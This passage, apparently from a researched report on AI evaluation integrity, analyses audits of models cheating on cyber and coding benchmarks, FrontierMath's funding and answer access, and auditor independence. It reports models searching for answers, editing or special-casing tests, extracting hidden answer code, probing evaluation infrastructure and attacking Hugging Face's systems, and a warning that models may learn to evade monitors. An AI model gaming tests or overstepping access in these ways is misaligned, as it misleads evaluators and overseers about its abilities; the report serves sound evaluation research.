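In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode reported far more cheating on the same puzzles. They ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The models could search the web and read pages, and in the first round they had no instructions about cheating.

The models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. In 78 of those passes, the model also did something the team classed as cheating, which left 132 clean passes, or 26.1% of runs. Every model cheated in at least one run except an older DeepSeek model, which didn't pass any tasks in that round. Counting failed attempts too, the models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, nearly always by searching the web.

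Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, first read each record. It missed evidence deep in long records, so the team added a program that flagged suspicious searches and commands. The model then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person reviewed any disagreements that remained. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, although the program and the human reviewer should have limited any bias in its own favour.

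The UK's AI Security Institute also published an audit that month of cyber tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. One model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure after a configuration mistake made its task impossible. The same month, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI models being tested had attacked Hugging Face's systems in search of a benchmark's answers.

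### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from what each team counted, and what it counted as a share of.

| Audit | What the team counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | Passes due to cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with any cheating, as a share of all runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with any cheating, as a share of passes | 37.1% |
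| AI Security Institute, its own cyber tasks | Attempts, as a share of all runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Attempts, as a share of all runs | 33.0% |

The 15.4% and 37.1% figures differ because they have different denominators. But 0.3% and 15.4% are both shares of all runs, so the denominator doesn't explain why the second is about 50 times the first.

The models are probably a large part of the explanation. CAISI's logs went back to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the only two that successfully looked up Cybench solutions were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest. The later study tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8. Its models also had a search tool, whereas those in CAISI's logs had to fetch web pages by writing commands or code. The search tool made a difference, because 161 of the 167 runs with attempted cheating involved a web search.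 *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave its models no internet access, and they exploited its tasks at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The definitions of cheating also differed. CAISI counted a pass as cheated only if people confirmed that cheating had produced it. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for the name of the puzzle or competition, even if the search found nothing useful and the model then solved the puzzle itself. The 26.1% is therefore a low estimate of what the models could do honestly, just as CAISI's figures are low estimates of cheating.

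The rate of cheating depends on the kind of task, even when the evaluator and its methods stay the same. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. An overall rate for "frontier models" therefore means little unless the kind of task is also reported.

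### What happened when models were told not to

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with two sets of instructions. The short set told the models to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test environment. The strict set listed the forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% in the original test to 18.6% with the short set and 8.5% with the strict one.

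| | No rule | Short rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, clean passes out of all passes | 2 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 19 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 of 5 | invalid run | 1 of 4 |
| All models, clean passes as a share of runs | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| All models, all passes as a share of runs | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |

The paper reports that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score from 2 clean passes to 10 passes in total. But when the team told GPT-5.4 not to cheat, it solved 9 puzzles cleanly, so it must have been able to solve most of the puzzles it had looked up. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of attempted cheating without a rule against it, at 65.2%. With the short rule, its passes rose from 19 to 20, all of them clean, although it still tried to cheat on two of the three tasks it didn't pass.

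The same goes for the average. Under the short rule the models passed 36.0% of runs without cheating, so their real ability was at least that high. The original 41.5% was therefore probably inflated by about 6 points, rather than the 15 between 41.5% and 26.1%. Cursor's rerun of SWE-Bench Pro gave a similar result, since Opus 4.8 could still solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Subtracting every cheated pass will often underestimate a model. But even a clean pass may depend partly on memory, because solutions to these puzzles have been online since 2024 or earlier.

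Each model attempted each task only once under each rule, and the team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by four tasks through chance. Opus 4.8's passes fell by more than that under the strict rule, from 20 to 14. With 22 models to compare, a drop this large in one of them could still be chance, or the threat may have made the model too cautious. Kouremetis and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance overall, and clean passes were about equally common under the two rules.

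Even with the strict rule in the prompt, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in seven cases a model referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The models searched the web less under the rule but probed the test environment slightly more, in 20 runs compared with 15. Seven models probed it only under the strict rule. Evaluators who add such a rule to the prompt therefore still have to isolate the test.

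### Tasks that no honest model can pass

All of these audits depend on someone recognising cheating in a long record. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this by treating a pass as evidence of cheating. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions tell the model being tested to stop and point out any such conflict, so a model that passes has almost certainly followed the tests instead.

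The team altered the tests in two ways. It either changed a single expected result, or kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it, so that no ordinary program could satisfy both. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered the first way and 54% of those altered the second way. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks altered the first way.

Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or that returned different results for the same input. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Making the test files read-only therefore helped more with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, fair tasks.

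The wording of the instructions again had a large effect. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. With the strictest prompt, o3's rate was still 33%.

GPT-5's 76% on *ImpossibleBench* measures how often it cheats when honest work has failed and a shortcut is available. The model can see and edit the tests, gets up to ten attempts with feedback, and can never succeed honestly. On a normal benchmark, honest work fails only on the tasks the model can't solve, and often there is no shortcut. The 76% is therefore not the share of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench score that came from cheating. CAISI found no successful cheating by GPT-5 on 498 normal SWE-bench Verified tasks.

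Because every pass was a violation, the team could also measure how well AI auditors detect cheating. The auditors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. If an auditor with the SWE-bench detection rates flagged 10% of a model's runs, with no false alarms, the true cheating rate would be between 15% and 24%. Newer auditors may do better, and a web search for the answer is probably easier to spot than a subtle special case in the code, but these results are a good reason to treat detected cheating rates as lower bounds.

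### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

After an auditor finds cheating, the evaluator must still decide how to score those runs. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously run in its standard set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

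| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the test's reliable range |

The second row comes from Buntz (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, which also quotes METR as saying it doesn't consider any of the numbers "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. Under the most generous rule, it was far ahead of every other model.

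The estimates can vary this much because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In a simplified version of the calculation, a model's log-odds of success (the logarithm of its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing) fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. A model that passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks then has a time horizon, the task length at which it passes 50% of the time, of 8.5 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the second figure to 65%, the log-odds fall more slowly and the time horizon rises to about 150 hours, far longer than any task tested.

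Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a leaderboard because it gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating. It is riskier in a safety test, which is meant to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. The cyber study suggests that models can often complete the tasks they cheated on by legitimate means, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Leaving the cheating runs out also affects the estimate, because it removed several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. It is better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

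METR did make a broader judgment, based on its other evidence, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but the post still reported the high rate of cheating.

### The newest models

In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The data come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%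 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's other benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is no obvious favouritism, since Nvidia's open-weight model was among the worst for reward hacking.

These figures compare companies at one point in time, so they don't by themselves show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models have improved. Another recent test, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, gave much less flattering results for OpenAI. It places a shortcut to the answer in every task without expressly forbidding the model to use it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in September the lowest cheating rate was 48.2%, for OpenAI's Astra, and the highest was 81.5%, for Grok 4.6.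 In one CheatBench case, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them, and then opened the file.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes results in which Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest CheatBench rate by October, at 11%. Muse Spark 1.3 was next lowest at 39%, so any OpenAI model on the list was at 39% or higher. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a newer version that behaves better, but the set-up probably matters too. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks and 100% of tasks such as writing reports. A test with only 25 scenarios could easily miss a weakness like this. If a habit appeared in one situation out of 20, a random set of 25 would miss it 28% of the time.

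In both tests, Opus 5.5 cheats much less than the Grok and Gemini models, which is useful to someone choosing between them. Correcting a benchmark score for cheating also requires knowing what share of the tasks have a working shortcut and what share of those the model can't solve honestly. If 10% of tasks have a shortcut and the model can't solve half of those honestly, a model that takes the shortcut 50% of the time gains 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and one that takes it 4% of the time gains 0.2 points. On a benchmark where almost every task has a shortcut, as BenchJack found on nine of the ten benchmarks it tested, the first model could gain up to 25 points.

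A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding what it does. METR warned of this in June, The Decoder reports. It called the obviousness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring and said it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might "have learned to evade detection". Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to avoid monitors. Impossible tasks are a partial check on this, because a pass shows that the model took a shortcut, even if it hid the shortcut from an auditor. They would not catch a model that recognises them as tests and behaves well only on them.

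## FrontierMath and the question of who pays for the test

Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests, but many evaluators can't afford to, and their funding often comes from a developer whose models the test will rank. The research group Epoch AI built and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it and then used it to advertise its own models.

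### The sponsor behind the benchmark

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians write the problems. A model answers by submitting a short Python function, and a program compares the function's output with the known result. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in the much harder Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has made only 12 of the 350 problems public.

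On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's financial support until the announcement. Epoch acknowledged the support in a footnote to a new version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention there that OpenAI could see most of the answers.

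Few people noticed OpenAI's role until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described what the contributors had known. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not even to email about the problems, so most assumed that only Epoch would have them. Many didn't know that OpenAI was involved.

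Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this had been a mistake. He said the contract prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and how much of the data OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have insisted on openness with its contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one. Its later formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, differs slightly in saying that the agreement didn't stop Epoch from telling contributors an AI company was the sponsor, and that Epoch needed permission only to make OpenAI's role public. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. In that case, the contract doesn't explain why many contributors heard nothing, and Epoch accepts the blame for not telling them.

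### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division of the private problems as it stood before Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026.

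| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The last column gives the number of held-out problems, which Epoch keeps back so that it can compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. The Tier 4 set is more secure because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions. For Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions. A developer with only the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them. It could also train a model on the questions by rewarding its most common answer, as Wang and Heckel did with other benchmarks. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either.

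Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would be much better, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it and developers often don't notice what they are training on.

A lab can also benefit from the questions without training on them. OpenAI had the answers, so it could have run the test on dozens of experimental models and kept the training methods that produced the best scores, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. OpenAI says it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

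When OpenAI announced the o3 score, the held-out set did not yet exist. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January that Epoch was still developing it. He believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI was "certainly" not going to allow an independent assessment.

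### Two scores for o3

Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI had released it, and the model scored about 10%. The headline number in OpenAI's December results was higher, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that those results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.

The gap has several innocent explanations, and more than one is probably right. The released o3 was a different model from the one announced in December, and Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for cost and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The December model also used more computation for each answer. In the livestream announcing it, OpenAI's Mark Chen attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in *Nobody’s Perfect*. Epoch suggested that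 OpenAI may also have used better scaffolding, and that its result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the later set of 290 that Epoch used.

The change of problems alone can't easily explain the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, the same model would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed every new problem.

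How an evaluator runs a model can greatly affect its score. OpenAI reported that its smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath when told to use a Python tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the model scored 11% with Epoch's own scaffold.

The lower o3 score is also some evidence against the worst suspicion, that the model had memorised the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch's test. A model that had memorised 60 of them would have scored about 20% without doing any mathematics, and the released o3 scored half that. This evidence doesn't extend to the December model, which Epoch never tested.

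### Comparing seen and unseen problems

The direct way to look for misuse is to compare a model's scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the first group.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 seen problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 42% of the 53 held-out ones. To judge the 10-point gap, take the standard error of each score:

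seen: √(0.52 × 0.48 / 237) = 3.2 points

held out: √(0.42 × 0.58 / 53) = 6.8 points

The standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 6.8²) = 7.5 points, so its 95% margin is about 15 points either way. The true gap could be from 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the seen ones. Epoch rightly calls the difference statistically insignificant, but that doesn't rule out an inflated score. With a true gap of 25 points, the overall score of 50% would be about 20 points too high, because the seen problems make up 82% of the set.

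Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set, so adding more seen problems would never bring the margin below 13 points. To reach a margin of 5 points with the same split between seen and held-out problems, Epoch would need around 2,500 problems in all, almost nine times as many as it has.

On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out problems, solving 11 of 20 (55%) compared with 7 of the 28 seen problems (25%). The formula above is unreliable for groups this small, but Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways the 18 successes could have fallen between the two groups, shows that a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Two earlier OpenAI models showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 seen problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, and finds no evidence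 of over-fitting. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were held out.

Three results in the same direction suggest that the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier. This weakens the test, because an easier held-out set can hide inflation. If a model with no inflation would score 25 points higher on the held-out problems, a model whose seen score was inflated by 15 points would still score 10 points higher on them and show no sign of inflation.

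Scores from other developers' models can be used to correct for this, since no other developer has had the questions or the solutions. Suppose a rival model scores 45% on the seen problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 35% on the held-out ones. That would suggest the seen problems are about 10 points easier for every model, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap would not be suspicious. If the rival scored 45% on both, the gap would be more suspicious. Epoch has tested many rival models and could publish their scores for both groups.

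Even this comparison would not detect the advantage of having a good private benchmark. If OpenAI had used the seen problems to choose between training methods, and the chosen method made its models better at mathematics, their scores would rise on both the seen and the unseen problems.

### Nearly full marks

In May 2026 Epoch disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released the revised benchmark on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone Epoch corrected 12 and deleted 7, so scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable.

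Errors in the answer key can also expose a leak, because a model that has learned the key will repeat them, whereas a correct solution would be marked wrong. Epoch could check old runs to see whether OpenAI's models gave the key's wrong answers more often than other companies' models did. This check would not need a held-out set, but it would work only for errors in the answers, not for badly worded questions.

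In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. The best score had been about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra also solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives each model's best score at any effort setting, which biases the scores upward a little, but hardly enough to matter here.

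OpenAI's access to the questions can't explain much of this result. The revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of the other 41. Epoch had held out 20 problems before the revision, then deleted seven from the whole tier. If it kept the same division, at least 13 held-out problems remain. Astra missed only one problem, so it would have solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never seen.

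Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% (36 out of 41), although its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the private problems. Earlier in the year, Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the same tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems*, so paying for the test evidently didn't guarantee OpenAI first place.

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, which a model can reach without the reasoning the problem's author intended. The combinatorialist Jay Pantone found that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to his two problems were valid but relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have avoided much of the work on one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch allows web searches, and a mathematician would have been glad to find that preprint,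 but the problem tested something easier than planned.

### Problems without an answer key

Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, but the new algorithm needs fewer once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a version checked in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, found by an internal Claude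 model.

Anyone can run the checker to see whether the proof is correct, so the result doesn't depend on an evaluator keeping an answer secret or on a contract between a sponsor and a test-maker.

Selective reporting also has a different effect on open problems. The best score from 1,000 versions of a model may be luck, but a proof is still a proof even if it is the only one found in 1,000 attempted problems. The developer can still exaggerate how often the model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator, since developers usually keep the failures, the cost and the amount of human help private. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August, however, its researcher Noam Brown said that the team had tried other major problems without success, as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten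 Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark measures how often models succeed on a fixed set of problems. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and hard enough that solving one would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean.

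| | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |

Astra's 3% is two conjectures out of 68. Besides lacking an answer key, the Erdős test has harder problems and requires a model to write its whole argument in Lean. One OpenAI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A low score may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

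In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. Reaching that total cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. An announcement that Astra had solved five famous problems would have been true but would have given customers a poor idea of what they could get for $300.

The grader is much harder to cheat than those that BenchJack defeated. The model works in an isolated environment and can't tamper with the checker, which runs in a separate one. The checker replays every step of the proof, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and confirms that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture. The translation of a conjecture into Lean can still contain mistakes. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom then reviewed those translations.

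This kind of test gets used up quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Future models may train on those proofs. Epoch can drop a conjecture when testing models trained after it was solved, but the test will shrink each time.

### Evaluators that developers pay

A proof checker can't settle most questions a buyer or a regulator has about a model. Someone has to design a test, run it and judge the result, and developers often choose and pay that person. LMArena said in January 2026 that its business of selling evaluations to the laboratories it ranks on Chatbot Arena had reached an annual rate of $30 million within four months of launch. A ranking can stay honest under such an arrangement, but the company now has a financial interest in keeping those laboratories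 as customers.

A second developer, xAI, paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. It also disclosed that network errors, most of which it counted as failures, had lowered the score. One unflattering result doesn't prove that Epoch is independent, but it is some evidence, because an evaluator that only wanted more business from xAI could have delayed the test until the connection improved.

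METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure, but an evaluator still needs access to a model before its release, and the developer decides who gets it, for how long and on what terms. For example, OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Public funding doesn't solve this problem either. The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute found a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

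The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators that includes METR, has proposed a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency. The standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement guarantees auditors clients but doesn't by itself make them truthful, and in one Indian state it had made them less so.

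### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which scholars of AI auditing often cite, describes a two-year experiment run with the state's regulator. It covered 473 factories, about half of which were randomly assigned to a different audit system.

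Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

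The changes reinforce each other, as an example shows. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $10,000 by honestly reporting a bad result, and would face a $40,000 penalty if someone discovered a false good report. Lying is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%, so the regulator would have to repeat many measurements to deter it. If a central fund pays the auditor and the client has no say in the next assignment, the auditor gains nothing by lying, and even rare checks are enough to deter it.

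The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A regulator that adopted only central payment might see less improvement.

For AI, the re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator can rerun a sample of tests on the same model, and Epoch's test of o3 shows how quickly this can reveal a difference. Random assignment is harder because very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. Developers also have reasonable security concerns about giving access to an unfamiliar evaluator. Another difficulty is that a repeated smoke measurement has a right answer, while a benchmark can itself contain errors. Within 19 months of FrontierMath's announcement, over 40% of its problems had needed correction or removal, although Epoch had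 every reason to get them right. Changing who pays would probably not have prevented that.

### The case for sponsorship

Epoch defends the original arrangement by saying it needed the money. It approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, although the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. At the same rates, the 2,500 problems needed to compare scores on seen and unseen problems more precisely would cost $1 million to $5 million.

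Money may not be the main limit. Scientific American reports that only a small group of people could write questions as hard as Tier 4's. Academic grants are also slow, and a benchmark that takes two years to fund may be too easy by the time it is ready. Tier 4 was too easy 14 months after it opened. A developer has the money, wants the result soon and knows what its models can't yet do. On this view, there would have been no FrontierMath without OpenAI's money in 2024, and the sponsored benchmark has been useful even to people who distrust OpenAI, since it also recorded Anthropic's lead.

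This is a good argument for taking the money, but it doesn't justify the other terms. OpenAI could have paid for the problems without receiving the solutions, or received them only after Epoch had tested the model. Besiroglu himself thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. A benchmark also doesn't have to rely on a single sponsor. The Erdős benchmark took its questions from a public website and costs about $20,000 to run on one model. But four of the first five models scored zero on it, so it can't distinguish between those four, and sponsors will probably still have to pay for questions of intermediate difficulty.

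Epoch has since tried a different arrangement for a second collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch owns this benchmark outright and covers part of the cost, mostly mathematicians' pay, by selling access to the programs that check solutions. Any company can buy access on the same terms, and there are no answers for a buyer to see. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

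## Whether gaming changes the overall ranking of models

A buyer who distrusts one benchmark can look at a ranking that combines many. If developers game only some tests, and by different amounts, the errors might largely cancel out. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind looked for signs of gaming in one such ranking and found few.

### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

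score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The equation can be used to compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 3. Model P scores 50% on the first, and model Q scores 50% on the second. A third model, R, scores 82% on the first and 18% on the second. Since σ(1.5) = 0.82, R's ability is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and, by the same reasoning, 0.5 units below the second's. The second benchmark is therefore 1 unit harder than the first. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so Q's ability is 1 unit higher than P's. The real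 calculation uses all the scores at once and also estimates each benchmark's slope.

On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

A single number summarizes a model's ability fairly well because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, though it can't describe everything a model does. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.79 between those from the same field. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicts, and several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. Gaming SWE-bench would also produce a score above the prediction, so these results can't distinguish gaming from a focus on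 code.

### Benchmarks that developers report

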